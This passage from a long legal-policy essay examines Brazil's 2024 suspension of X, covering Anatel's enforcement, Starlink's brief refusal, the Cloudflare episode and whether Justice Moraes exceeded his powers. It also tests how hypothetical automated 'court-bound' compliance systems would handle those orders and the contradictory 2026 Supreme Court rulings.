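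Users could still get around the block by setting their phones to use a foreign DNS service or by using a VPN. With a VPN, their internet provider would see only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. According to Anatel's guide, both methods are easy for people who know about technology but uncommon among average users. Encryption also made the fine hard to enforce, because providers could not tell which VPN users were visiting X. The authorities would probably have had to identify them from their posts there.

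### Starlink's refusal

Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, had about 150,000 subscribers in Brazil, according to an April 2024 news report that Moraes quoted in his order. That was more than a third of the country's satellite internet customers but a small part of the whole market. Moraes had frozen Starlink's bank accounts to help cover X's fines, and the company had appealed.

Starlink then told Anatel informally that it would not block X, according to Carvalho's *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (2024). MercoPress' *Starlink not banning X in Brazil* (2024) reported that Baigorri disclosed the refusal in a television interview and said Starlink could lose its licence. Anatel had given Starlink's parent company the right to operate its satellites in Brazil until March 2027, so it had considerable leverage over the company.

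Starlink gave in on Tuesday 3 September, a day after the panel's vote, according to Interaksyon's *Starlink backtracks, complies with order blocking X in Brazil, says regulator* (2024). It still called the freezing of its assets illegal, but said "we are complying with the order to block access to X in Brazil", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Starlink Backs Down, Agrees to Block X in Brazil* (2024).

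The refusal lasted only a few days and affected only Starlink's own customers. It ended quickly at least partly because Starlink wanted to keep doing business in Brazil, whereas X had been harder to threaten once it closed its office there. Anatel's willingness to use its power over licences also mattered. A regulator that disliked the court's order could have passed it on to every provider, as Moraes required, and then been slow to act against the one that refused.

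### Cloudflare and the return of X

On 18 September Anatel found that people in Brazil could open X again. They did not need a VPN, and some were using ordinary wi-fi, the news site Congresso em Foco reported. Anatel first responded that the court's decision had not changed and that the agency was checking the reported cases.

X had moved its traffic to Cloudflare's servers, which carry traffic for many websites. A block that worked only through the providers' DNS should have survived the move, because the site's name stayed the same. At least some providers had therefore probably been blocking X's old IP addresses, and those blocks stopped working when the addresses changed.

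If providers had blocked the new addresses, they could also have cut off unrelated sites, because hundreds of sites on a shared server can have the same IP address. For this reason, Anatel advises judges in its guide to block IP addresses only as a last resort.

Anatel worked out a solution with the telecommunications companies and Cloudflare, and said it hoped this would restore the block. Its statement accused X of deliberately defying the court, according to Congresso em Foco's *Alexandre de Moraes multa X e Starlink em R$ 5 milhões*. X said its return had been involuntary. Moraes rejected this explanation and set a fine of 5 million reais a day for X and Starlink.

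He also told Anatel to suspend access through Cloudflare and two similar companies, Fastly and EdgeUno, and through other servers set up to evade the block, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024). If Anatel had read this as covering all the traffic those companies carry, it would have had to cut off many unrelated sites. It had instead been working with Cloudflare to separate X's traffic from everyone else's.

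Starlink had refused to block X, but in the Cloudflare episode the block failed without any provider refusing. The providers that had blocked X's old addresses were still blocking them, but X could change its servers whenever it liked, so carrying out the order once was not enough. Somebody had to keep testing the block and decide how much damage to other sites was acceptable in repairing it.

By 24 September, X's lawyers had told the court that the company would block the accounts, pay the fines and name a representative, the Argentine newspaper Página|12 (2024) reported. X eventually paid about 28.6 million reais in fines, according to A Gazeta do Acre. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after more than five weeks, and Anatel began notifying the providers the next day.

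### Lula's government

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva publicly supported the court. The day after the order, Correio Braziliense's *O X da questão na regulação das redes* (2024) reported him saying that anyone who invests in Brazil is subject to its constitution and laws. The statement was not a legal defence of the order, which critics thought exceeded the court's powers, but it gave no hint that he would defy the court.

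Anatel's conduct is better evidence of the executive's position than one remark by the president. The agency makes many of its own decisions but belongs to the executive branch. It passed on the order promptly, put pressure on Starlink and helped to restore the block. It could have obstructed the court by asking Moraes which addresses he meant, sending the providers a vague notice, ignoring Starlink's refusal or treating X's return as a technical problem for the providers to solve. There is no sign that a minister or any other executive body told it to do so.

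If Moraes had issued the same order in 2022, Anatel might have come under pressure from a government much friendlier to Musk. Lula's predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, welcomed Musk to Brazil that May and called him a "legend of freedom" for his planned purchase of Twitter, as X was then called. Press reports that Moraes quoted in his order said Bolsonaro's communications minister had pressed Anatel to approve Starlink faster. The minister admitted this but said he had lobbied for other companies too.

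## Did the Brazilian court exceed its powers?

The court probably exceeded its powers on some points. Its fines for people who used a VPN to reach X and its freeze on Starlink's money are the hardest measures to defend. The suspension has a firmer legal basis, although it cut off some 20 million people in a dispute that began with nine accounts.

### One judge in several roles

The police inquiry behind the orders concerned threats to officers working on Moraes's own cases, according to the Supremo Tribunal Federal decision that X published. The Conselho Federal da OAB, the federal council of the Brazilian Bar, noted in a petition that the case went to him because it was connected to an earlier one.

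In April 2024 Musk said X would stop complying with Brazilian orders to block accounts. Moraes responded by naming him as a suspect in an existing inquiry and opening another into whether Musk had obstructed justice and incited crime. By the end of August Moraes had fined X, frozen the assets of another Musk company and suspended X. Meanwhile, X was telling Brazilians to choose between democracy and Moraes. The objection is that a judge should not rule on someone he has put under investigation and who is publicly attacking him.

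A similar complaint arose in the criminal case against Bolsonaro over an alleged coup plot. In an interview with Lawfare, Laís Martins agreed that Moraes appeared as accuser and possible victim while also voting on the outcome, as the plotters had allegedly planned to kill him. But she thought it superficial to criticise this mixture of roles without examining how it came about.

The court's defenders can answer that if insulting a judge removed him from a case, any defendant could get rid of a judge he disliked. They can add that the other four justices on the panel would have formed a majority without Moraes's vote. The finding that X had disobeyed hardly depended on his impartiality, because the company itself had announced that it was disobeying. His several roles matter much more for decisions that required discretion, such as which accounts to block and whether to investigate Musk.

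### Sealed orders and whole accounts

Moraes had sought to remove at least 140 accounts from X, often through sealed orders that gave no reasons, according to Platformer's *X gets banned in Brazil*, which cites The New York Times. Some secrecy makes sense in an inquiry into threats against police officers, since people had also posted personal details of the officers' families. It is harder to see why the court should withhold its reasons from the company that had to carry out the orders.

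The critics' strongest legal support is Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which voids a court order to remove content unless the order identifies the content clearly enough for the platform to find it. Moraes quoted this provision in his decision, but his order of 7 August required X to block the accounts of nine people, and any groups they ran, without limiting the block to particular posts. Blocking an account also stops its owner's lawful posts, including future ones. Alliance Defending Freedom, an American advocacy group that petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the suspension, adds that Article 220 of Brazil's constitution forbids all political, ideological and artistic censorship.

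The court's defenders can reply that Article 19 covers when a platform owes damages for its users' posts, whereas these orders came from a criminal investigation. The First Panel had held in a similar case that free speech does not protect illegal acts, and that the constitution and the law allow judges to take precautionary measures against them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Article 19 applies.

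Platformer also criticised Musk for not fighting the orders in court, as Google and Meta do with overbroad requests, sometimes successfully. This criticism is only partly fair, because the First Panel had denied X standing to challenge the orders. Only the account holders could object, and they would have had little to argue against in a sealed order without reasons.

### Suspending the whole network

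Zanin gave the clearest account of the legal basis when he voted to confirm the suspension. Article 139 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order any coercive measure needed to make someone obey a court. Article 12 of the Marco Civil lists temporary suspension among the penalties for internet companies that break the rules. Article 139 is very broad, so whether the court exceeded its powers depends largely on whether the suspension was proportionate.

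Critics consider the suspension of X far out of proportion. The Inter-American Commission has called blocking entire platforms an extreme measure that must meet strict legal requirements, according to the Inter-American Law Review. Platformer argued that silencing millions of ordinary users threatened Brazil's democracy at least as much as the disputed accounts could have.

But the court had tried fines and warnings first, and X could end the suspension at any time by meeting the three conditions, as it eventually did. This persuaded some groups that might have been expected to object. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Supremo Tribunal Federal de multa* (2024), a statement by a digital-rights group, called the suspension proportionate because X had repeatedly disobeyed. The Conselho de Comunicação Social, a media council of Brazil's Congress, also sided with the court.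 Nakano and Saldanha e Silva, in *Platform Suspension Orders*, acknowledge that the measures might look excessive but think the case shows how hard platforms are to regulate.

Justice Flávio Dino compared X to a company that operates a motorway, Congresso em Foco reported. If dangerous criminals were escaping and a court ordered the company to stop traffic, he asked, could it refuse because that would violate the criminals' freedom of movement? The comparison is a good argument against letting a company choose which court orders to obey. But it doesn't help much with proportionality, since a court that closed a motorway for five weeks would also have to justify the effect on other drivers.

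Moraes gave two further reasons for acting urgently. He predicted that X would spread disinformation before the municipal elections that October. He also cited 8 January 2023, when supporters of Bolsonaro attacked state buildings in the capital. The court had already convicted more than 221 people over the attack and had described in its judgments how organisers used social media and messaging apps to gather the crowd.

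The election argument is the weakest part of his reasoning, because it blames the network for what its users might write later. Alliance Defending Freedom cited his warning that X could help "extremist populist groups" as proof of political censorship. The party Novo argued in its own challenge that the suspension threatened the fairness of the elections. But the case for the suspension does not depend on the election argument, because X was openly disobeying the court and none of the three conditions for lifting the suspension concerned the election.

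One of those conditions was a representative in Brazil. Article 1.138 of the Civil Code requires a foreign company authorised to operate in the country to keep a permanent representative who can accept court papers. Without one, anyone suing the company has to go through foreign courts. A website can reach Brazilians without having a business there, but X did have a Brazilian company, and Moraes held that its foreign owners could operate in the country only through that company.

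### Fining people outside the case

The Bar did not ask Moraes to lift the suspension. In its petition of 31 August it asked him to reconsider or explain the fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X, and it relied on three guarantees in Article 5 of the constitution:

- There is no crime or penalty without an earlier law. The Bar argued that a judge cannot create an offence and set the punishment for it.
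- Nobody loses property without due process. The users were not parties to the case, and the fine would apply automatically to anyone who got round the block.
- Everyone facing a penalty has a right to be heard. The order did not explain how a user could defend himself or whether the judge would consider what he could afford.

The fine for users was the same as the daily fine Moraes had first set for X itself. The Bar also doubted that fining users would make the company obey.

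Zanin thought Article 139 covered the VPN fine as well as the suspension, and stressed that both were provisional. His view has some merit, because a suspension has little effect if anyone is free to evade it. Still, a power to make a party obey does not obviously extend to penalising millions of people who have never received an order. Data Privacy Brasil, which defended the suspension, considered the fine disproportionate.

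Justice Fux's reservation would have removed most of the problem. Nunes Marques (2024), in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.190 Distrito Federal*, records that Fux would have spared people outside the case unless they used X to get round the court's order by posting illegal material, such as incitement to crime. His version would have protected someone who used a VPN to read football news. Moraes's revised wording still named VPNs as an example, so that person could not be sure of being safe.

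### Starlink's money

X had too little money in Brazil to cover its fines, so Moraes sought to collect them from Starlink. On 24 August he found that the two companies formed a "de facto economic group" under Musk's command and were therefore liable for each other's debts. He relied on Article 50 of the Civil Code, which in his reading lets a creditor collect from another company in the same group, and on similar rules in labour and tax law.

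Starlink objected that it was not part of the case. The precedent Moraes quoted supports Starlink to some extent, because it concerns partners who deliberately misuse a company for unlawful ends. Musk might have done that, but Starlink owned no part of X's Brazilian company. By Moraes's figures, Musk held 50.5 per cent of the shares in Starlink's parent, so much of the money at risk belonged to other investors. The decision also put Musk's stake in X at only 9.2 per cent, although he had acquired X in 2022.

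Moraes had a practical reason for the freeze, since fines do little to deter a company that can close its office and leave an empty bank account. He also believed that Musk had personally decided to disobey. But this reasoning better supports seizing Musk's own shares than freezing the money of a company with other owners.

The freeze also received less scrutiny than the suspension. *Twitter/X ban ratified by Supreme Court of Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024) reported that Zanin rejected Starlink's appeal and that the panel did not discuss the matter when it confirmed the suspension on 2 September. Correio Braziliense (2024) reported private doubts within the court about both the freeze and the VPN ban.

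### Whether anyone could review the orders

Novo asked the Supreme Court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the VPN fine, while the Bar challenged only the fine. Justice Nunes Marques, who received both cases, wrote on 4 September that the Bar's challenge was important enough for the full court and asked the prosecutor general for an opinion.

A week later, the prosecutor who had recommended the suspension replied to both challenges. Gonet Branco (2024), in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental n. 1.188/DF*, advised the court to dismiss them without examining their merits. He cited precedents under which the court acts through its full bench, its panels, its president and each justice, so that a decision by any of them is the court's own. A party may use the appeals the rules provide, but nobody can bring a constitutional challenge in the Supreme Court against the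 court's own decisions.

If he is right, a single justice's order does count as the court's in Brazil. The argument also makes procedural sense, because otherwise losing parties could keep starting new cases. But it establishes only who made the decision, and a court can exceed its powers whether it acts through one justice or all eleven. If nobody outside the court can review what it did, a lot depends on how carefully its members check one another, and in this case the panel voted online in a single day.

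### Critics and lawsuits in the United States

The strongest criticism from abroad concerned other orders. In a report on Brazil, the Republican-majority US House Judiciary Committee accused Moraes and other officials of regularly ordering platforms to remove accounts worldwide. It said the targets were often critics of the Supreme Court and that the orders harmed free speech in America. The committee has an interest in protecting American users, and American law protects speech more than Brazil's does. The suspension of X applied only in Brazil, so the report bears more on how Moraes uses his powers in general than on whether the suspension was legal.

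Two American companies, the video platform Rumble and Donald Trump's company Trump Media, sued Moraes in the United States to stop him from enforcing orders against right-wing users' American accounts. They argue that the orders violate the US constitution. Rumble has a direct commercial interest because its service has been unavailable in Brazil since February 2025.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court's president, Edson Fachin, allowed the federal government's lawyers to defend Moraes (Levorato 2026, *Fachin autoriza AGU a defender Moraes nos EUA*). He reasoned that the lawsuit was really about decisions Moraes had made as a judge, which other justices had confirmed. The lawyers had offered their help first, so the executive was again working with the court. An American judgment against Moraes might free the companies from his orders in the United States, but it would not decide what Brazilian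 law allows him to do.

### The ruling on platform liability

The court has since claimed a broader power over social networks. Under Article 19, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had ignored a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the justices ruled 8–3 that the article was partly unconstitutional. Courts can now hold platforms liable for some illegal posts that no judge has ordered removed, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case* (2026), an article produced by the newspaper's automated newsroom. The old rule still applies to e-mail and private messages.

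The Brazilian Report noted that, before the ruling, the platforms' lobbyists had argued that such a change would be censorship, because companies would delete satire and journalism to be safe. The justices said their rules would apply only until Congress passed a new law. But Congress had already chosen a rule in 2014, and three justices dissented from replacing it.

The court softened the ruling on 17 June 2026. It confirmed that liability is not automatic and that a company can argue there was reasonable doubt about whether a post was illegal, according to Diario Libre's *Brasil endurece su ofensiva contra los gigantes tecnológicos*. Platforms must take steps to prevent crimes such as child sexual exploitation and terrorism, and they must keep a legal representative in Brazil. In 2024 Moraes had to rely on general company law to require a representative.

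Diario Libre reported that the court gave companies 60 days to comply, but The Rio Times describes the 60 days as a proposal by Fux that the court has yet to settle. Fux has also proposed letting companies rebut the presumption that they were at fault. The court has scheduled the four remaining appeals, from Google, Facebook, the internet body NIC.br and the free-speech group Artigo 19 Brasil, for 16 December 2026.

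The court made these rules in a way that answers some of the complaints about the X orders. The full court decided, the companies could appeal, and the justices spent more than a year clarifying the ruling. But the rules reach much further, covering every large social network rather than one company that disobeyed. In May 2026 President Lula signed decrees to enforce the platforms' new duties, and 29 members of Congress proposed suspending the decrees.

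### What software could find in an order

A system that checks whether an order is plainly outside the court's powers, as the conditional rule requires, would have to recognise these problems. It could find signs of most of them in the text:

| Objection | What the text shows | What somebody must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge in several roles | One justice decided | Whether his involvement made him partial |
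| Blocking whole accounts | Names of people, but no posts | Whether Article 19 applies to a criminal inquiry |
| Suspending all of X | The block covers the whole network | Whether milder measures would have been enough |
| Fining VPN users | A penalty on people outside the case | Whether Article 139 allows it without a more specific law |
| Freezing Starlink's money | One company pays another's fines | Whether the two form a single group |

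None of these signs is enough to justify refusing an order. Single justices make about four fifths of the court's decisions, so a system that refused orders signed by only one justice would refuse most of them. Orders also often bind people outside the case for good reason, as when a judge tells a bank to freeze a debtor's account. A system that refused all such orders could almost never block a website, because internet providers are rarely parties to the case.

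Article 19 looks easier to check, since it voids an order that lacks a specific detail. Software could search the order of 7 August for links to particular posts and report that it found none. But that finding would matter only if Article 19 governed the order, which the two sides dispute. The software could also wrongly apply Article 19 to the suspension of 30 August, which listed no posts because it was a penalty for disobedience, not an order to remove content.

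The VPN fine comes closest to an error that a machine could catch. One sentence states the fine, its amount and whom it covers, and the system could search the statutes for a law that forbids using a VPN to reach a suspended site. If it found none, it would still have to decide whether a judge's general power to enforce orders authorizes the fine. Zanin thought it did, but the Bar disagreed.

Partiality is the hardest problem to detect, because the evidence lies outside the order, in other inquiries and in what Musk and Moraes had said about each other. Sealed orders are also difficult to assess. If the system receives only a command without reasons, as platforms often did, it can check the signature and the addresses but not the reasoning. A judge could therefore get a doubtful order past the system by leaving the reasons out.

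## What would a court-bound system have done with the orders against X?

Under all five rules, a court-bound system at Anatel would have blocked X. The rules differ only when an official's instruction conflicts with a court order, and nobody in the Brazilian government told Anatel not to block X.

Suppose that in 2024 Anatel had a system that turned a court order into a list of web addresses and sent the list directly to the internet providers' equipment. An executive-first system would have followed Anatel's leadership, which began notifying providers on the day of the order, as Correio Braziliense reported. On 13 September the government's lawyers also asked the Supreme Court to reject the challenges from the Bar and the party Novo, arguing that X should stay suspended until it complied, according to Jornal Panorama Minas. An executive-first rule therefore doesn't protect people from an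 overreaching court when the executive agrees with the court.

To separate the rules, the last two columns of the table add an invented minister who tells the system to leave X open.

| Event in 2024 | As it happened, all five rules | Minister objects: executive-first, final-judgments, suspend-and-refer | Minister objects: every-order, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August: Moraes orders the block | Blocks X at once; some 20 million people lose access | X stays open | Blocks X at once |
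| 30 August: he suspends the instructions to Apple, Google and the providers | X stays blocked, through Anatel | X stays open | X stays blocked, through Anatel |
| 2 September: the panel confirms the block | No change | X stays open | No change |
| 18 September: Anatel finds that X is back, through Cloudflare | Must find new addresses; blocking them may cut off other sites | No block to repair | Must find new addresses, with the same risk |
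| 8 October: Moraes lifts the suspension, after X pays its fines | Restores X | X was open throughout | Restores X |

The final-judgments system would have followed the minister for all five weeks. The panel's vote on 2 September confirmed only a provisional measure, and X could still appeal (Fortune, 2024). Under the suspend-and-refer rule, X would have stayed open because it was open when the order arrived, although the people who received the case could still have decided to block it.

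If a minister had instead told the system to keep X blocked after 8 October, the executive-first and final-judgments systems would have obeyed him, and the suspend-and-refer system would have left the block in place while it waited for a decision. Only the every-order and conditional systems would have restored users' access on time.

None of the rules covers the problem that arose in September. ABRINT, a group representing internet providers, warned that X now shared many of its addresses with banks and large internet platforms, according to *X update allows app to bypass Brazil ban*, and providers waited for Anatel's instructions. Moraes had ordered a complete suspension, so a system that took the order literally could have blocked the new addresses as soon as it found them and cut people off from their banks. The system's designers would need to limit how much harm it may do to others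 before it stops and asks the judge.

### Instructions that lasted a few hours

In his order of 30 August, Moraes told Anatel's president to act immediately, but item 2 gave Apple, Google, internet providers and other companies five days to obstruct X. Apple and Google had to remove X from their app stores and create technical obstacles to its use on iPhones and Android phones. They had to do the same with VPN apps, and Moraes named seven as examples, including Proton VPN and NordVPN. The order closed with a general command to comply immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the five-day deadline.

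Moraes issued the order late on a Friday and suspended all of item 2 a few hours later, according to Techdirt's *Brazil Bans ExTwitter In Battle With Musk*. Neither Apple nor Google had removed anything by then. iMore's *X still banned in Brazil* described this as noncompliance, but the companies still had most of the five days left to comply.

If the app stores had carried out court orders automatically and at once, they would have removed X and the seven VPN apps on Friday evening. They might also have removed every other VPN app, since the seven were only examples, and disabled the copies already on people's phones. A few hours later they would have had to undo all of this. Relisting an app is easy, but some of the harm would have been permanent. Data Privacy Brasil points out that journalists and investigators rely on VPNs. A reporter who lost a secure connection to a source that evening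 might not have found the source again.

A system that waited until the fifth day would have had nothing to undo. It would have obeyed the order just as a system that acted at once would have, because the deadline allowed companies to act on any of the five days. A rule that systems must obey courts therefore also needs to cover timing. Waiting isn't always safer, since the owner of a bank account that a court has ordered frozen can empty it on the first day. A reasonable default would be to act at once when delay would defeat the order, and to use most of the time allowed when acting would hurt people outside the case.

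The instructions to internet providers could have caused a different mistake. A fast system at a provider would have blocked X under item 2, then lifted the block when Moraes suspended that item, even though item 1 still required the block and Anatel was passing that order on. To avoid this, the system would have to record every order that requires a block and lift the block only when none of them is still in force.

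Moraes also suspended item 2 only until the parties had responded. Techdirt found it unclear whether "the parties" meant just X or also Apple and Google. In September, X's lawyers told the court that the company would comply. A system that applied the order literally could have counted this as the response, revived item 2 and removed the VPN apps just as the dispute was ending. That would probably have been wrong, because Moraes had asked the panel to confirm only the block and the fine on users.

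A system that relied on summaries could also have wrongly concluded that Moraes withdrew only the instruction to Apple and Google, because the Supremo Tribunal Federal's (2024) description of Novo's challenge mentions no other withdrawal. In its description of the Bar's challenge, the court wrote that Moraes had suspended the instructions to all the companies, which matches his own account.

### Freezing money by computer

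Brazil already automates part of the work of obeying courts. Judges use a system called Sisbajud to send orders to banks electronically. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, developed it with the Central Bank. The CNJ (2021) and the CNJ's regulation describe the main steps:

1. A judge enters an order to freeze money, obtain information or lift bank secrecy.
2. Sisbajud uses a national register of bank customers to find out where the person or company has accounts.
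3. The banks carry out the order and send coded replies through the Central Bank's file-exchange system.
4. The judge can read each reply by 8 a.m. on the working day after it arrives.

This is close to the every-order rule, because the judge's order reaches the bank without going through a minister, and no step checks whether the judge had the power to give it. But the courts still depend on the Central Bank for the file exchange, so a government that gained control of the Central Bank could interrupt the exchange.

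In the system's manual, the CNJ (2024) reported that banks respond to more than 96 per cent of orders and that it was trying to reduce the number of missing replies. Until a bank replies, the judge may not know whether the money is safe. Freezing too much is another risk. Suppose a judge wants to freeze 100,000 reais, and the debtor has that much at each of three banks. If every bank freezes the full sum, the debtor loses the use of 300,000 until somebody releases the extra 200,000.

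A newer manual from the CNJ describes more frequent file exchanges, shorter response times and a "permanent" freezing order. Faster exchanges give debtors less time to move their money, but also give judges less time to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

Moraes may have used Sisbajud against X and Starlink, but this is unconfirmed. Either way, the banks acted quickly. He signed the order to pay the fines on 11 September, and Citibank and Itaú told the court the next day that they had fully complied, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). They moved 18.35 million reais to the federal government's account at Banco do Brasil. Congresso em Foco reported that 7,282,135.14 reais came from X and 11,067,864.86 from Starlink, so Starlink paid about 60 per cent of X's fines. The two sums add up to exactly 18.35 million, which suggests that the banks took what they found in X's accounts and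 the rest from Starlink's.

The freeze may have covered far more money than X owed. Starlink said it could no longer carry out financial transactions in Brazil, according to Axios' *Musk slams Brazil judge over Starlink frozen accounts, X shutdown threat* (2024). Congresso em Foco reported that Starlink's customers included the armed forces and the electoral courts, and Brazil was about to hold municipal elections. Starlink planned to provide free service if necessary, so these customers did not face an immediate loss of service. Still, if the freeze covered all of Starlink's money, a system with data on X's funds could have frozen only the 11 million reais that X lacked, and the court would have collected the same amount.

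After the transfer, Moraes released both companies' accounts. The decision became public on Friday 13 September, as JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reported. But X stayed blocked because it still had no representative in Brazil.

### Bringing X back

Read literally, Moraes's order would have ended the suspension automatically once X met his three conditions. Software could have checked two of them fairly easily. Payment of the fines would appear in a bank record, and Moraes had told X to prove the appointment of a new representative through São Paulo's company register. Checking whether X had complied with every court order would have been harder, especially when the orders were sealed.

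The amount of the fines also changed. The transfer of 12 September covered everything X owed at the time, so a system checking that condition would have marked it as met. Digital Policy Alert's *Confirmed suspension of X, formerly Twitter, in Brazil* dates Moraes's new daily fine, imposed over X's return through Cloudflare, to a week later. The system would then have had to change the condition back to unmet.

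X then told the court that it had paid the fines and asked to return, but it had sent the money to Caixa, a state-owned bank, instead of the court's account at Banco do Brasil. Plantão 190 reported that Moraes did not accept the fines as fully paid until the deposit was corrected. He told Caixa to transfer the money immediately. The prosecutor general would then give an opinion on X's request, and Moraes would decide.

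X's lawyers had promised payment by 24 September, and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, so the mistake could have prolonged it by two weeks at most. The delay it caused was probably much shorter, because the prosecutor's opinion and the judge's decision took up some of that time.

A system that checked only the Banco do Brasil account would have kept millions of people off X because of a clerical error, even though Caixa, a state-owned bank, already had the money. A system that accepted X's receipt might have restored the network sooner, but a dishonest company could send a false one. A more useful system would have asked Caixa to confirm the deposit, moved the money to the right account and told the judge.

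When Moraes lifted the suspension, he gave Anatel 24 hours to restore access. Anatel had to notify 20,000 internet providers, according to The Verge (2024). Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reported that some users had X back on 8 October, but some providers fully restored it only the next day. Automation could have made this faster if each provider had kept a record of its changes. Without one, a system could remove the original block and miss the later measures against X's traffic through Cloudflare.

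### What if the system had refused part of the order?

The conditional rule allows a system to refuse an order that is plainly outside the court's powers. The two orders most likely to meet that test were the freeze on Starlink's money and the fine of 50,000 reais a day for people who used a VPN to reach X. But the rule as written would not have let a system refuse either, because reasonable lawyers defended both.

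Even if the system had found the fine plainly unlawful, it would not have protected the users. Under the conditional rule, it would then have followed the minister, and the government's lawyers had asked the court to reject the challenges to the fine. The rule can restrain a court only when the court acts against the executive's wishes. To protect users, the system's designers would have to make it take no action on any order it found plainly unlawful, whatever the minister wanted.

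Suppose they made that change and also lowered the threshold, so that the system refused any order that a body as respected as the Bar considered unlawful. It would then have refused the VPN fine. The Bar's objections make a good case for refusing, and the fines were large. Fining 600 people for one day would have raised more than the 28.6 million reais that, according to ABCD Jornal, X paid before its return. Refusing would have done little lasting damage to the court's authority, because X would have stayed blocked and the court could still have collected the fines later.

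The panel, however, had confirmed the fine, although Fux had a reservation about whom it should cover. Justice Cármen Lúcia explained in her vote that Moraes had not banned VPNs in general and that the fine covered only people who used them to get around the suspension. The Bar had written its petition against the order's original wording, two days before the panel adopted a narrower version. A system that refused because of the petition would have overruled the panel based on an argument partly about wording the panel had since changed.

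A system that refused the Starlink freeze would have overruled Moraes and Zanin but not the panel, which had not discussed it. The freeze hit a company with other shareholders, and some evidence suggests it was a poor way to make X obey. In his order of 30 August, Moraes himself wrote that the fines and the group's joint liability for them had been "totally useless", because X was still disobeying. The freeze also briefly hindered the block, because Starlink had told Anatel that it would not block X until Moraes reversed the freeze, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. An analyst quoted by NPR (2024) thought X gave in because it was losing millions of users, and the advertising revenue they brought, in its third-largest market. If so, the suspension might have worked without Starlink's money.

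But a refusal to freeze money is much harder to reverse than a refusal to fine people. If the system had declined, Starlink could have moved its money abroad before a judge reviewed the refusal. Zanin had also already considered something close to the question the system would have faced under the conditional rule. Correio Braziliense reported that he rejected Starlink's request because he found no flagrant illegality to justify intervening, although he did not examine the merits. To reach the opposite conclusion, the system would have needed to be very confident in its reading of Brazilian company law.

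The lower threshold would also have affected other orders. Novo considered the whole suspension unlawful, so a system that disobeyed orders when their legality was in serious doubt might not have blocked X at all. In Israel, it would probably have sided with Karhi over the broadcasting regulator, because the wording of the statute supported him.

Legislators can restrain judges more openly than a machine can. After X returned, Crusoé's *O saldo da briga entre Moraes e o X* reported that Brazil's Senate was debating a constitutional amendment to limit decisions by single justices. If parliament set a clear limit, such as a ban on nationwide suspensions by one justice, a system would need much less legal judgement to check an order against it.

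The system could have frozen Starlink's money at once but held back the transfer to the government until Starlink's appeals had ended. That would have temporarily disobeyed the transfer order of 11 September and left X's fines unpaid for longer, though X could have ended the delay by paying them itself.

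## What would a court-bound system do when judges contradict each other?

A court-bound system would need a further rule for choosing between judges, because the five rules only settle conflicts between a court and a minister. In September 2026, days before Brazil's presidential election, three Supreme Court justices issued contradictory orders about the same social media posts, and no minister had told anyone to disobey. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court justices back to feuding with each other*, counted three such rulings in four days.

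### Three orders about a saint

Brazilian law declares Our Lady of Aparecida the patroness of Brazil. On 23 September a rumour spread online that Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son and Lula's main rival in the election, wanted to strip her of that title. The rumour was false. It drew on a bill that another politician introduced in 2007 and Congress shelved in 2008, according to Correio Braziliense's *Fux derruba decisão de Dino sobre posts de Nossa Senhora Aparecida* (2026). Without naming the senator, the comedian Antonio Tabet wrote on X that "the militia family" hated black women so much that it had decided to attack the saint, whose statue is black.

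The senator complained to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), Brazil's highest electoral court. Three of its seven judges also sit on the STF, and one of the three, André Mendonça, handled the complaint. On Friday 25 September he ordered the platforms to remove 1,125 posts, including Tabet's.

On Sunday another STF justice, Flávio Dino, quashed parts of that order. He told the platforms to restore Tabet's post and every other post they had removed for the same reason, because he was not certain enough that the posts were unlawful. Diario de Pernambuco's *Dino usou precedente sobre liberdade de imprensa para liberar posts* (2026) reported that he thought the remedy for abusing free speech should preferably be a correction, a right of reply or damages.

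On Monday night a third justice, Luiz Fux, suspended Dino's order until the full STF could consider it. X, Facebook, Google and TikTok's owner had 24 hours to resume complying with Mendonça's order and stop carrying out Dino's, according to *Fux susta decisão de Dino e retoma ordem contra fake news* (Junqueira, 2026). Each faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day and possible prosecution for disobedience. Fux did not decide whether Mendonça had been right to order the removals.

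Each side had reached its judge through an older case. Tabet asked Dino to extend a June ruling that had restored a post by the Novo party in the state of Paraná. The senator went through the platform liability case, which Fux was handling.

### The full court never ruled

Dino asked the STF's president, Edson Fachin, to put his order to the full court, and the justices expected to hear the case on Wednesday 30 September. Fachin decided not to schedule it. According to Correio Braziliense's *Nossa Senhora vira o novo cabo de guerra no STF* (2026), he feared another clash after the justices traded personal attacks at a session on a banking scandal earlier that month.

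The electoral court voted that Wednesday instead. JC's *TSE mantém decisão de retirar posts que associam Flávio Bolsonaro a boato* (2026) reported that five of its seven judges upheld the removals, while the other two would have removed only posts that were notoriously untrue. But the court let Tabet's post stay up, because one judge doubted that it referred to the senator. Mendonça changed his vote on this point. The next day Dino declared that his order no longer had any purpose, so the full STF had nothing left to decide.

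Fachin's delay therefore helped to settle what should happen to the posts. But it also left Fux's order in force in the meantime, and left undecided which judge could overrule which. Último Segundo's *Dino encerra caso no STF após decisão do TSE sobre posts* (2026) reports that Dino still maintained that the STF can review other courts' decisions on constitutional questions, and said that people could bring new requests. Fux had written that the constitution makes the electoral court the final authority on elections.

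### Which order was in force?

The every-order rule doesn't help here, because the judges disagreed about which order was in force.

Before it could obey any of the justices, a system would have to decide which of them had the power they used. If all of them did, the orders never conflicted, because Mendonça's order applied until Dino quashed it and applied again once Fux suspended Dino's order. If Dino had no power over the electoral court, Mendonça's order was in force the whole time. If Dino had that power but Fux could not suspend a colleague's order, the posts should have stayed online from Sunday.

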